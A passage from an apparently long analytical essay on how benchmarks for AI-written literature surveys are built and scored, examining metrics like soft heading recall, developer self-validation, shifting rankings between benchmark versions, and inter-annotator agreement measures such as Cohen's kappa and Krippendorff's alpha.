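That is a sensible result, since the generated survey has a near match for one heading out of two. But SurGE's results are hard to reconcile with its other structure score:

| System | Judged similarity to human outline | Soft heading recall |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 1.39 | 0.970 |
| Search and summarize, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.29 | 0.759 |
| StepSurvey | 1.20 | 0.976 |
| SurveyForge | 1.05 | 0.949 |
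| Search and summarize, GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.666 |
| Search and summarize, Qwen 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.790 |

The three systems that plan an outline before writing (AutoSurvey, StepSurvey and SurveyForge) have nearly perfect soft heading recall, but their judged similarity seems low. Su and colleagues don't state the range of the judged score, but its maximum must be above 1 because four systems exceed that. If it runs from 0 to 5, like their score for content, the best outline got little more than a quarter of the points. The two scores also rank the systems differently, with a Kendall's tau of only 0.33.

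The formula probably explains much of this. The similarities of 0 in the example are unrealistic, because headings in the same field share vocabulary and subject matter, so even unrelated ones usually have some similarity. Suppose instead that every pair of different headings has a similarity of 0.3, so that no generated heading matches any human one better than another. Soft heading recall is then 0.63 when each survey has two headings and 0.97 when each has 43, which is about the average for SurGE's human surveys. It is 0.71 when the generated survey has only five headings and the human one has 43.

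These figures are close to the real ones, although they describe outlines with no matching headings. The calculation is rough because real similarities vary, but it suggests that soft heading recall depends largely on the number of headings, and systems that plan in detail probably produce more of them. Su and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence that explicit planning is needed to capture the structure of a survey. The judged scores support this less clearly, since a simple search-and-summarize program came second, though it used a much stronger language model.

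Evaluators could easily test soft heading recall by scoring each generated outline against the human outline for a different topic. If the battery survey still got 0.9 against the headings of a computer vision survey, the measure would not be detecting matches. This matters beyond SurGE, because *DeepSurvey-Bench* also uses a version of the measure. The judged score has better support, since it is the one that Su and colleagues compared with the rankings of doctoral researchers.

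### What counts as coverage

SurveyForge's results show how much the meaning of "coverage" varies. Yan and colleagues, who developed SurveyForge, reported a "reference coverage" of about 0.4, which is a measure of precision. SurGE defines "comprehensiveness" as citation recall, and SurveyForge scored 0.087 on it. In SGSimEval, a judge rates how thoroughly a survey addresses the core topics, and SurveyForge scored 5 out of 5, slightly above the human average of 4.84.

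A reader who saw only one of these numbers could conclude that SurveyForge covers its topics perfectly or that it misses over 90% of the literature. Some of the difference arises because the tests ran it on different language models. Most of it must come from how the tests define coverage, since a survey can mention every major topic in battery recycling while citing two papers on each.

Coverage can have different meanings even within one benchmark. Sun and colleagues score it once for the outline, which should include the main directions of a field, and once for the text, where each chapter should include key subtopics and representative works. OpenAI Deep Research had the worst outline coverage of their four systems, 3.39 out of 5, and the best content coverage, 4.32. They explain that its outlines are short and often lack subsections. LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored higher on outline coverage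 (4.31) than on content coverage (4.03). Which system has better coverage depends on whether the reader wants an overview of the field or details about its parts.

Their quizzes come closer to measuring whether a reader could learn something from the survey. A language model answers questions using only passages from the generated survey. Some questions are general, such as how experts define the topic or how it developed. Others come from paragraphs in existing human surveys, and on these the four systems scored between 1.5 and 3.2 out of 10, with the human survey's score set at 10. The same systems had scored about 4 out of 5 for content, so fluent chapters on the right subtopics still lacked most of the details needed to answer the questions. But a generated survey can also lose points for including different details from those in the human survey.

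Sun and colleagues' "richness" score also measures something simpler than its name suggests. It divides the number of figures and tables by the length of the text, and doesn't measure whether they explain anything. LLM×MapReduce-V2 and human authors both included about 15 figures and tables per survey, but LLM×MapReduce-V2 scored 5.0 and the human authors 11.7, because its surveys were much longer.

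### The problem with criterion names

Criterion names caused confusion before generated surveys existed. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), David Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 165 papers in which people had rated machine-generated text, and found more than 200 different terms for the qualities rated. Researchers often used different names for the same quality and the same name for different ones, which made results hard to compare between papers.

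Anya Belz, one of Howcroft's co-authors, later developed QCET, a taxonomy of quality criteria, with other colleagues. It gives standard names and definitions to more than a hundred criteria, based on what researchers had measured in practice. Evaluators can use it to find the standard name for what they want to measure, or to check whether two published scores concern the same quality.

This line of work distinguishes between judging a text in its own right, in relation to the system's input, and in relation to something external, which is especially useful for survey benchmarks. SGSimEval's check of subheadings measures structure in its own right, while both of SurGE's structure scores compare it with an external outline. Calling the first "logical organization" and the second "similarity to the human outline" would be clearer than calling both "structure".

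Guo and colleagues add a further complication in SGSimEval by combining quality and similarity in one number. They calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 from the parts of the generated survey that best match the human one. One version of their score treats the human survey as perfect:

adjusted score = similarity × 5 + (1 − similarity) × quality score

With a similarity of 0.6, an outline that the judge gives 2 out of 5 ends up with 3.8, and one that the judge gives 4 ends up with 4.6. The gap between a poor outline and a good one shrinks from 2 points to 0.8. For outlines and text, the similarity uses only the five best matches, so a long survey can benefit from a few sections that resemble the human survey even if the rest doesn't.

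A second version replaces the 5 with the judge's score for the human survey. This is fairer to original work, but it can penalize a system for resembling a human survey that it outscored. SurveyForge's average fell from 4.33 to 4.17 under this version. Reporting the unadjusted score and the similarity separately would be more informative.

Guo and colleagues also use the heading "human consistency" for a test in which three language models, rather than people, chose between generated and human-written surveys. The models chose AutoSurvey's content over the human-written content only 30% of the time, although the LLM judge had scored AutoSurvey as high as or higher than the human surveys on all five content criteria. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to compare their scores with human experts' scores.

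Better names would not solve every problem, because a judge may not distinguish the qualities they describe. The lenient judge that Sun and colleagues used gave SurveyForge's surveys 5.00 on all five content criteria when it had no human survey for comparison. Shi and colleagues found that all four of their systems scored 99 or 100 for relevance, and concluded that this criterion no longer separates modern systems well.

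"Content quality" scores in SurGE are also nearly saturated, with all six systems between 4.56 and 4.93 out of 5. Su and colleagues define content quality as fluency, logic, clarity and the absence of repetition and errors. The highest score went to the search-and-summarize program with GPT-4o, which had recovered only 4% of the human references. Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes coverage and depth in "content quality", so a developer trying to raise that score would work on the substance of the generated surveys, whereas raising the SurGE score would mean working on their prose.

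### When developers write their own test

Several of these criteria come from teams that were also building a system. Su and colleagues object that AutoSurvey and SurveyForge use evaluation methods designed mainly to validate their own pipelines, which leads to "self-validation that favors design-specific assumptions". This can happen without dishonesty, because a team that believes good surveys depend on good outlines will build a system that makes good outlines and include outlines in its test.

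SurveyForge models its outlines on human ones, and Yan and colleagues then score those outlines. In one comparison, AutoSurvey, which writes its outlines without human examples, scored 81.8. SurveyForge scored 84.6 with outlines from random surveys as examples and 86.7 with outlines from related surveys. SurveyForge also favors highly cited papers, and it scores higher for citing papers that appear in well-known human surveys.

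Yan and colleagues could reply that good organization and well-chosen references are virtues in a survey, and that someone has to propose the first criteria for a new task. They also had 20 experts with doctorates compare anonymous surveys from SurveyForge and AutoSurvey. The experts preferred SurveyForge's outlines 74% of the time and its content 70% of the time, and the LLM judges' rates were within about a percentage point of these. Agreement between the LLM judges and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for outlines and 0.65 for content, compared with 0.79 and 0.71 between experts.

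This is good evidence that the judges apply the criteria much as experts do, but weaker evidence that the criteria are right, because the experts received the same guidelines as the LLM judges and were trained to use them. If the guidelines gave too much weight to balanced sections, both groups would make the same mistake. Asking a second group of experts which survey they would rather use, without giving them guidelines, would have tested the criteria themselves.

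A stronger defense is that other teams have since tested both systems with their own criteria:

| Tested by | Measure | AutoSurvey | SurveyForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Outline, out of 100 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| | Content, out of 100 | 73.9 | 76.3 |
| | Reference coverage | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Sun and colleagues | Outline, out of 5 | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| | Content, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Guo and colleagues, SGSimEval | Outline, out of 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
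| | References, out of 5 | 3.70 | 4.60 |
| Guo and colleagues, SurveyLens | Outline, out of 5 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Su and colleagues | Judged similarity to human outline | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| | Citation recall | 0.035 | 0.087 |

SurveyForge's advantage in references appears in both outside tests of references, including the one by the team that made the objection, even though Su and colleagues had replaced SurveyForge's search program with their own. The advantage in outlines is less certain, with SurveyForge ahead in two outside tests, level in one and behind in one. The advantage in content disappears in Sun and colleagues' test. SurveyForge's own benchmark therefore seems to have measured a real improvement but made it look broader than it was.

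The objection applies more strongly to SciSage, which Su and colleagues don't mention. In this system, a language model repeatedly criticizes the draft and sends it back for revision. Shi and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-32B, to write the sections, criticize them and score the finished survey. The revisions raised the score for critical thinking from 69.7 to 77.9 out of 100 and the score for document-level structure from 71.3 to 81.5. The surveys may have improved, but the revisions may also have tailored them to what Qwen3-32B scores highly. The rival systems ran on Qwen3-32B too, so a general bias toward its own prose would not explain SciSage's lead, but SciSage had also revised its drafts in response to that model's criticism.

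Human evaluators in Shi and colleagues' study mostly preferred the human-written surveys to SciSage's, but the paper's introduction reports the opposite. Shi and colleagues also found SciSage far ahead of AutoSurvey, whereas in SurveyLens, Guo and colleagues count AutoSurvey among the stronger survey-writing systems and SciSage among the weaker ones.

Researchers who test their own system don't always rank it highly. Three of the SGSimEval researchers had also developed InteractiveSurvey, which came fourth of the five systems they compared. Independent researchers can still choose criteria that favor some systems. Su and colleagues describe SurGE as independent of any method and had no system of their own in the comparison, but soft heading recall appears to favor systems that write long outlines.

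## What is missed when references are not rated for academic value?

A benchmark can rate generated surveys for critical analysis even if nobody has checked whether its human-written reference surveys contain any. *DeepSurvey-Bench* presents this as the main fault of earlier benchmarks. A survey with many citations and a sensible outline is probably popular and well organized, but it may not compare methods, criticize them or suggest what to study next. It can't serve as a standard for those qualities until someone has checked that it has them.

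Suppose a survey of battery recycling has 300 citations and describes forty recycling methods one after another, clearly and under sensible headings. A generated list of the same forty methods would score well against this reference. If a generated survey explained why two of the methods keep failing outside the laboratory, the explanation would not raise its word-overlap score and might lower it by taking up space. An LLM judge told to treat the human survey as a 5 would be using a list of methods as its standard for a top score.

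This reference has what the researchers call "surface-level quality" but lacks what they call "academic value". They somewhat overstate how far earlier benchmarks neglect academic value. For instance, their comparison doesn't credit SurveyScope with evaluating it, although Shi and colleagues rate critical thinking. But according to the same comparison, none of the three earlier benchmarks, including SurveyScope, had scored their human surveys on such qualities.

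### Seven criteria

Two researchers with long experience of writing surveys drew up the criteria, partly from published guidance on literature reviews. They divided academic value into three dimensions:

| Dimension | Criterion | What a good survey does |
|---|---|---|
| Informational value | Objective clarity | States a specific aim and explains why it matters |
| | Classification and evolution | Sorts methods into clear categories and shows how they developed |
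| | Datasets and metrics | Describes the field's important datasets and measures |
| Scholarly communication value | In-depth comparison | Compares methods systematically, with their strengths and weaknesses |
| | Critical analysis | Explains why methods differ and where their limits come from |
| Research guidance value | Research gaps | Identifies unsolved problems and explains their importance |
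| | Future work | Proposes specific research that would address the gaps |

Each criterion has a rubric that runs from 1 to 5. For critical analysis, a survey gets a 2 if it offers only "brief or generic evaluative comments" and a 5 if its analysis is "deep, well-reasoned, and technically grounded". A battery survey would get about a 2 for remarking that cost estimates vary and that more research is needed. It would get closer to a 5 for showing that the low estimates leave out the cost of collecting used batteries, and that including this cost changes which method is cheapest.

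In the current version, from August 2026, three LLM judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) apply the rubrics and the researchers average their scores. The prompts direct the judges to the parts of a survey where each quality should appear, such as the abstract and introduction for the objective, but don't include a human-written survey.

The human surveys therefore have no direct influence on a generated survey's academic scores. They serve as references for two surface scores, word overlap and heading similarity, and provide a human level for comparison. The researchers selected the surveys for academic value but used them as references only for surface quality. Their argument applies more directly to the benchmarks by Sun and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, where the judge reads a human survey while scoring a generated one. A carefully selected reference set could make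 a real difference there.

### From 1,125 candidates to 178 references

The search for well-cited surveys covered January 2022 to June 2026 and produced 1,125 candidates. GPT-4o rejected 598 based on their titles and abstracts, and another 81 had no usable text, which left 446 for the three graduate students to score. A survey got a student's vote if that student's scores on the seven criteria averaged at least 4. Surveys with three votes went into the benchmark, an experienced researcher decided on those with two, and the rest were excluded. The final benchmark had 178 surveys, or 40% of those the students scored.

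The high rejection rate is the best evidence for the argument, since all 446 surveys had passed the citation thresholds. But people also chose or checked the references in Yan and colleagues' benchmark and in SurGE, so those references may be much better than the typical well-cited survey. Scoring Yan and colleagues' 100 surveys on the seven criteria would show how serious the problem is, and would take less than a quarter of the work the students did.

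Averaging the seven criteria also lets in some surveys the researchers wanted to exclude. A survey needs 28 points to average 4, and it could reach that total with 5 points on four criteria, 4 on another, and only 2 each for comparison and critical analysis. According to the rubric for comparison, a survey with 2 points mainly "lists the characteristics or outcomes of different methods". A clear catalog of recycling methods with a good chapter on open problems could therefore become a gold standard. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion would prevent this.

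Conversely, a survey with an excellent analysis could be rejected for describing few datasets, so we can't assume that the 268 rejected surveys lacked comparison or criticism. The citation thresholds had already excluded any good surveys with few citations.

### High surface scores, lower academic scores

*DeepSurvey-Bench* tested AutoSurvey, SurveyForge and SurveyX. SurveyX searches for papers online, organizes each paper's contents into a tree of attributes before writing, and polishes the draft afterwards. The judges mostly gave the generated surveys more than 4 points on surface criteria, such as coverage and fluency, and less than 4 on academic ones. Across 40 generated surveys, the correlations between surface and academic scores were all below 0.40. The paper concludes that surface scores can't show whether a survey has academic value.

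Other researchers have found a similar gap. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, surveys from general-purpose language models were fluent and on topic but consistently weak in originality, synthesis and critical analysis. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSurvey*, introduce a survey-writing system unrelated to the benchmark despite its name. When they scored their surveys and AutoSurvey's on AutoSurvey's original criteria, both systems got 5 out of 5 for coverage, structure and relevance. More detailed criteria on a ten-point scale did separate the systems. SurveyX scored highest of the five systems tested for relevance, at 9.3, but lowest for depth, at 5.8.

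The gap therefore seems to be real, but its size is hard to interpret because a score of 4 means different things on different criteria. For fluency, a survey gets a 4 if its language is clear, formal and mostly free of errors, which a modern language model achieves with almost no difficulty. A 4 for critical analysis requires a meaningful interpretation of why methods differ, which many published surveys don't offer. If the fluency rubric had required elegant prose, the surface scores would have been lower and the gap smaller.

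Statistical factors also partly explain the low correlations. If nearly all the surface scores lie between 4 and 5, they vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. With only 40 texts, a measured correlation of 0.40 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.6.

The academic criteria also do not consistently receive the low scores. In the first version of the benchmark, from January 2026, the best score for structure was 3.95, while the best score for identifying research gaps was 4.15. The criterion for datasets and metrics, which is arguably about coverage, scored lower than critical analysis in eight of the nine combinations of system and language model. In the August version, human evaluators gave all three systems between 3.9 and 4.0 for future work but between 3.2 and 3.6 for comparison and critical analysis.

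The generated surveys seem to lack comparison and criticism more than the other qualities that the researchers call academic value. This fits the PhD students' comments on the surveys from *SurveyAgent-HKA*. One student preferred a human survey on recommendation systems because its clear comparison of methods helped with understanding the field. Language models can easily produce a list of future directions, and a rater may find the list convincing without knowing whether any are worth pursuing.

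### Accurate claims and useful guidance

A survey can sound analytical and still be wrong, so *DeepSurvey-Bench* sampled ten claims, with their cited papers, from each of 40 surveys with high academic scores. Two doctoral students and an experienced researcher judged 94% of the 400 claims to be factually correct. They found that the cited papers directly supported 91% of the claims and that the citations were reliable for 93%, meaning that the papers existed, had the right bibliographic details and reported the findings attributed to them.

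The researchers conclude that surveys with high academic scores generally rest on sound evidence. That may be true, but they checked no low-scoring surveys. If the evidence in those were equally sound, the academic score would not indicate accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also caution that the percentages don't describe all the generated surveys, in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a review of benchmarks for AI research systems.

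The 91% figure also seems high compared with the benchmark's automatic check, in which a language model found support for only about half of the claims. Part of the difference arises because the automatic check counts claims without citations as unsupported, whereas the evaluators looked only at claims with citations. If a survey makes 100 claims that need a source, cites one for 55 of them, and 50 of those citations support the claim, it gets 50% on the automatic check and 91% on the manual one. The manual check still indicates whether the citations are accurate, but it can't detect claims that should have had one.

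Research guidance is harder to check because someone has to use the survey. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving a coding agent eight hours to improve neural networks that solve equations from physics. The agent had a survey from their system, one from SurveyForge, a highly cited human survey or no survey. Its average error on four problems, using the best of three attempts, was 0.015 with their system's survey, 0.065 with the human survey, 0.129 with no survey and 0.163 with SurveyForge's.

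These averages depend almost entirely on one problem, a wave equation. On the other three problems, the agent's average error was 0.017 both with Yang and colleagues' survey and without any survey. For the wave equation, the agent searched their survey, found no technique designed for such problems and invented one. Yang and colleagues argue that the survey had given the agent a deeper understanding of the subject. That is possible, but they used one survey per condition and reported only the best attempts, so luck could also explain the result. It would take many more topics and attempts to find out whether surveys rated highly for research guidance help with research.

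Raters' scores can differ even from simpler measures of usefulness, such as quizzes. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI Deep Research scored below LLM×MapReduce-V2 on Sun and colleagues' quizzes (1.97 against 3.19 out of 10), although its content score was higher. They also sort evaluations into five levels, from surface plausibility to scientific contribution, and treat the top level as a goal for future work. *DeepSurvey-Bench*'s measure of academic value goes beyond surface plausibility, but it is still a rater's judgment of how analytical a text appears.

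### Does disagreement with other benchmarks mean it is better?

*DeepSurvey-Bench* also compares its rankings with those of three other benchmarks. Kendall's tau was between 0.36 and 0.45, so its rankings and those of each other benchmark put roughly seven in ten pairs in the same order. We would expect this if the other benchmarks measure surface quality and *DeepSurvey-Bench* measures something else.

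But we would also expect the benchmarks to correlate weakly if some of them were unreliable. When only the human references changed, rankings of summarization systems by BLEU or ROUGE-1 differed about as much as the benchmarks' rankings do, even though the metric was supposed to measure the same quality each time. A benchmark that ranked surveys at random would correlate even less with the others, so a weak correlation alone doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

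To show that it is better, the researchers would need a standard independent of all four benchmarks. The January version includes a test that comes close. Human annotators compared pairs of surveys on the same topic and chose the one with more academic value, and the researchers report that the academic scores matched these choices well. But since the annotators were choosing by academic value, the test was bound to favor a score designed to measure it. Asking them which survey they would rather use would have been a fairer test.

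Another option is to compare *DeepSurvey-Bench* with an evaluation that targets similar qualities. *SurveyWeave* includes one, WeaveEval, which scores synthesis and new insight separately from coverage and presentation. If both evaluations measure academic value, their scores on these qualities should agree much more with each other than with scores from a benchmark of surface quality.

### Are the human surveys an upper bound?

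*DeepSurvey-Bench* reports scores for its human-written surveys as an upper bound for the generated ones. But the students had selected these surveys for high scores on the same criteria, so the surveys' high academic scores reflect the best 40% of the candidates and are not typical of human-written surveys in general.

This matters for the comparison with machines. In the August version, the human evaluators' scores for the seven criteria average 3.75 for SurveyX, 3.59 for SurveyForge and 3.52 for AutoSurvey, all below the average of 4 that a human survey needed for a student's vote. But 60% of the human surveys hadn't met that standard either, so these generated surveys, written by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, might be about as good as a typical well-cited human survey. This is only a guess, because different people scored the two groups. Having the same evaluators score a random sample of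 the 268 rejected surveys would show whether it is right.

The selection of references could also account for part of the apparent contrast between the machine-written surveys' good surface quality and their poor academic value. The students picked human surveys for their academic scores and not for their surface scores, which tends to make the human lead look larger on academic criteria.

Newer systems may already exceed the supposed bound. Yang and colleagues had students and researchers blindly compare their system's surveys with human ones on six computing topics, with four people judging each pair. The judges preferred the generated survey's depth in all 24 judgments and its overall quality in 20, but its writing in only 12, with two ties. The PhD students, by contrast, preferred human surveys to those from *SurveyAgent-HKA*, which ran on older and smaller models.

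This result may not mean that machines can now write deeper surveys than people. Yang and colleagues were testing their own system, and their instructions defined depth partly as fine-grained technical detail, which the system is designed to extract from papers and program code. They had also chosen the human surveys for being influential and popular, with between 56 and 576 citations, and nobody had screened them for academic value. The human surveys may just not have been very deep, which is the problem *DeepSurvey-Bench* warns about. Comparing the system with some of the 178 selected surveys would help to show whether that explains the result.

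### Opposite rankings in January and August

The most serious reason for doubt is that the two versions of *DeepSurvey-Bench* reach opposite conclusions about SurveyX. The table shows the scores of surveys written with GPT-4o. The January scores come from an LLM judge and the August scores from the human evaluators:

| System | Informational, January | Informational, August | Communication, January | Communication, August | Guidance, January | Guidance, August |
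|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 3.42 | 3.54 | 3.40 | 3.27 | 4.08 | 3.73 |
| SurveyForge | 3.43 | 3.53 | 3.68 | 3.45 | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| SurveyX | 3.30 | 3.81 | 2.85 | 3.52 | 3.78 | 3.90 |

SurveyX came last on all three dimensions in January and first on all three in August, when the researchers reported that the LLM judges also rated it the best system overall. It had the lowest score on six of the seven individual criteria in January and the highest on six of the seven in August. Yet both versions report close agreement between the LLM scores and human ratings.

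Some of the August differences are small. The 40 surveys came from three systems, only about 13 each, so SurveyX's lead of 0.07 over SurveyForge in scholarly communication could easily be due to chance. But in January SurveyX had trailed SurveyForge by 0.83 on the same dimension, and chance probably can't explain why such a large gap disappeared. In January SurveyX came last on all three dimensions with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though with Claude 3.5 Haiku it came last only on scholarly communication.

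Several things changed between the January and August versions. In January, GPT-5.1 was the only judge and scored each survey three times. In August, the researchers averaged the scores of three other models. The three graduate students who had selected the reference surveys were also the human raters in January, and they scored 20 surveys written with three language models. In August, two doctoral students and an experienced researcher scored 40 surveys, all written with GPT-4o. The researchers also seem to have generated new surveys, because the August scores are averages over repeated generations. SurveyX searches for papers online, so running it again later could produce quite different texts.

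Because all of this changed at once, we can't isolate the cause. If the surveys stayed much the same, at least one of the rankings is wrong, and close agreement with human raters didn't prevent the mistake. If the surveys changed, both rankings could be right, but then a system's position depends heavily on when someone ran it. Either way, a developer who relied on the benchmark to choose a system would have rejected SurveyX in January and picked it in August.

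The researchers could separate the explanations by having GPT-5.1 score the August surveys and the three newer judges score the January ones. If GPT-5.1 also ranked SurveyX first on the August surveys, the surveys must have changed. If the newer judges ranked SurveyX first on the January surveys, the choice of judge would explain the difference.

Some outside evidence supports the January order. Yang and colleagues ran the same three systems on another language model, MiMo-V2.5, with topics from five disciplines. SurveyX scored 5.76 out of 10 for depth, behind AutoSurvey (7.17) and SurveyForge (7.49), and it remained the lowest of the three when they repeated the scoring with three other judges. They had a competing system of their own, but no obvious reason to favor two of its rivals over the third. Their criteria for depth overlap with those of *DeepSurvey-Bench*, particularly on critical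 analysis and future directions. But they scored different surveys, so SurveyX may still have earned first place with the ones the August evaluators read.

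## What does high agreement between annotators show?

High agreement between annotators suggests that they applied the criteria in much the same way. Benchmark designers usually present it as evidence that the labels are sound, but the annotators could all have been wrong. Some high figures don't even show much consistency, because very different sets of labels can produce 94% agreement. Close agreement between LLM scores and human ratings is also limited evidence, since both versions of *DeepSurvey-Bench* reported it, but one ranked SurveyX last and the other ranked it first.

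### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Suppose two battery researchers each read 100 surveys and mark every one "keep" or "reject" for a reference set. If their labels match on 94 surveys, percent agreement is 94%. But two people who labeled the surveys at random would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

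kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. If both researchers keep half the surveys, they would both keep 25% by chance and both reject another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. If both keep 95%, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, without reading anything. The same percent agreement can therefore give very different kappas:

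| | Labels evenly split | Labels mostly "keep" |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 47 | 92 |
| Both reject | 47 | 2 |
| Only the first researcher keeps | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second researcher keeps | 3 | 3 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | 0.37 |

When most labels are "keep", each researcher rejects only two out of every five surveys that the other rejects, compared with 47 out of 50 when the labels are evenly split. A program that marked every survey "keep" would agree with each researcher on 95 surveys, slightly more than the researchers agree on with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

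The kappa of 0.37 doesn't prove the researchers were careless, because they rejected only eight surveys between them, too few to show whether they can recognize a bad one. With 100 surveys, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.79 to 0.97 for the evenly split labels and from about 0 to 0.8 for the unevenly split ones.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. It averages the share of annotator pairs who agree on each item and estimates chance agreement from all the labels together, so different people can label different items. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

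alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also works when some labels are missing or when the labels are scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers can treat 4 versus 5 as a small disagreement and 1 versus 5 as a large one. For the two sets of labels in the table, alpha is 0.88 and 0.37, the same as kappa.

Many papers describe these numbers with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0.88 is "almost perfect" and 0.37 is "fair", although the researchers disagreed about six surveys in both cases.

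### When nearly every label is the same

The same thing happens in published evaluations. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, trained a model to answer medical questions by scoring its answers against criteria that other language models had written. To check such criteria, they had two medical experts answer four yes-or-no questions about each of 272:

| Question about the criterion | Percent agreement | Kappa |
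|---|---|---|
| Is it medically valid? | 99.3% | 0.50 |
| Does it test a single requirement? | 90.1% | 0.57 |
| Is it clinically relevant? | 93.0% | 0.48 |
| Is it different from the other criteria? | 93.0% | 0.36 |

The experts had the highest percent agreement on medical validity and the lowest on whether a criterion tested a single requirement, but their kappa was highest on that second question.

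The published pass rates explain the kappa of 0.50. Each expert rejected just two of the 272 criteria as medically invalid, and one of the two was the same. If both had been the same, kappa would have been 1. If neither had been, it would have been slightly below 0. The coefficient therefore depends on the three criteria that at least one expert rejected. The experts agreed that almost all the criteria were valid, but these labels can't show whether they would agree on which criteria were invalid if more of them were.

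The gap is wider in *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), a collection of research proposals by computer science students and their reviews of each other's drafts. Two instructors independently graded each of 55 draft proposals on 36 criteria, using scales of two or three points. Their weighted agreement, a form of percent agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, averaged 0.79, but alpha averaged only 0.20. For the student reviews, which had 24 separate criteria, the averages were 0.89 and 0.13.

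Zyska and colleagues consider weighted agreement more informative than alpha for criteria with very uneven labels. On several of these criteria, more than 90% of the scores were the same, which can bring alpha close to 0 even though the instructors hardly ever differed. The most extreme case is a pair of criteria for extra points in the student reviews, with a weighted agreement of 0.98 and an alpha of −0.01.

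But weighted agreement isn't corrected for chance. On a three-point scale, quadratic weighting gives three-quarters credit for scores one point apart, so two instructors who picked scores at random would reach 0.67, or 0.50 on a two-point scale. The instructors' weighted agreement on the seven criteria for methodology was only 0.62, with an alpha of 0.18. If nearly all of these scores had been the same, weighted agreement would have been much higher, so uneven labels can't be the main reason for the low alpha. The instructors seem to have had difficulty agreeing on which proposals had a sound methodology.

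The right measure depends on what the scores are for. Weighted agreement suits a student who wants to know whether another instructor would have given a very different grade. Alpha is more relevant to a benchmark designer, who needs scores that separate better texts from worse ones. The instructors' 0.79 would be poor evidence that their scores could be used to rank the proposals.

### What the annotators were judging

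Agreement coefficients also depend on the question annotators answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests research reports against long lists of requirements that a language model derived from Wikipedia. For example, a report on the history of roguelike video games should state that the genre is named after the 1980 game Rogue. Two annotators independently marked whether a report met each requirement fully, partly or not at all. Over 3,695 judgments, kappa was 0.84 before a third annotator settled the disagreements.

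In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed experts two reports on the same topic and asked the much broader question of which was better overall. Three experts, from a group of 16 with at least a master's degree, judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time. The order of the reports was random, so chance agreement is about 50%, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.714 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.43.

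These figures and those from other benchmarks cover a wide range:

| What annotators judged | Source | Annotators per item | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a report states a given fact | Huang and colleagues | 2 | Kappa 0.84 |
| The academic value of a survey, August version | *DeepSurvey-Bench* | 3 | Alpha 0.84 |
| Whether a survey is usable as a reference | Su and colleagues | 2 | Kappa 0.79 |
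| The academic value of a survey, January version | *DeepSurvey-Bench* | 3 | Kappa 0.76 |
| Four qualities of a medical criterion | Zhu and colleagues | 2 | Kappa 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Which of two research reports is better | Lv and colleagues | 3 | Kappa 0.43 |
| The quality of a student's proposal | Zyska and colleagues | 2 | Alpha 0.20 on average |

Annotators agree more about whether a report states a fact than about which report is better because the first question is narrower. Both annotators look for the same sentence when they decide whether a report explains where the name "roguelike" comes from. Huang and colleagues also told them to ignore outside knowledge and not to accept a mere mention of the subject. An expert deciding which report is better has to weigh everything at once. Two experts might agree that one report covers more and the other is clearer, but still choose differently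 because they weigh coverage and clarity differently.

Lv and colleagues set no fixed weights for these qualities because they wanted to capture how people trade one against another. They only suggested an order of priority for when the qualities conflicted. Agreement also varied by topic. It was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. They suggest that agreement was higher for law and science because reports on those topics are easier to verify.

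The experts' task was also harder than most comparisons, because Lv and colleagues had screened several reports on each topic and kept the best two. Yan and colleagues' experts compared surveys by SurveyForge and AutoSurvey, and one system usually won. Kappa between those experts was above 0.7. People can therefore agree fairly well about which text is better overall if the texts differ enough.

A narrow question doesn't guarantee high agreement either. The medical experts answered yes-or-no questions and the instructors used short scales, yet both pairs had lower coefficients than the students who scored surveys for *DeepSurvey-Bench* on qualities as broad as critical analysis. This may be partly because the surveys they scored varied more in quality. The students accepted about 40% of them, so they had both good and bad surveys to agree on, whereas the medical experts approved almost everything.

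Asking annotators narrower questions can also shift the difficult judgment to whoever decides which facts a good report should contain. Annotators could agree perfectly on whether a battery survey mentions the inventor of a certain shredder, but their agreement wouldn't show that the survey should mention the inventor.

Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Huang and colleagues compared three LLM judges with the final human labels, and each judge agreed more closely with the labels once "partly" and "not at all" were merged. One judge's agreement score rose from 0.63 to 0.87 because disagreements between the two merged answers no longer counted, even though its decisions hadn't changed.

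### How annotators can agree on the wrong labels

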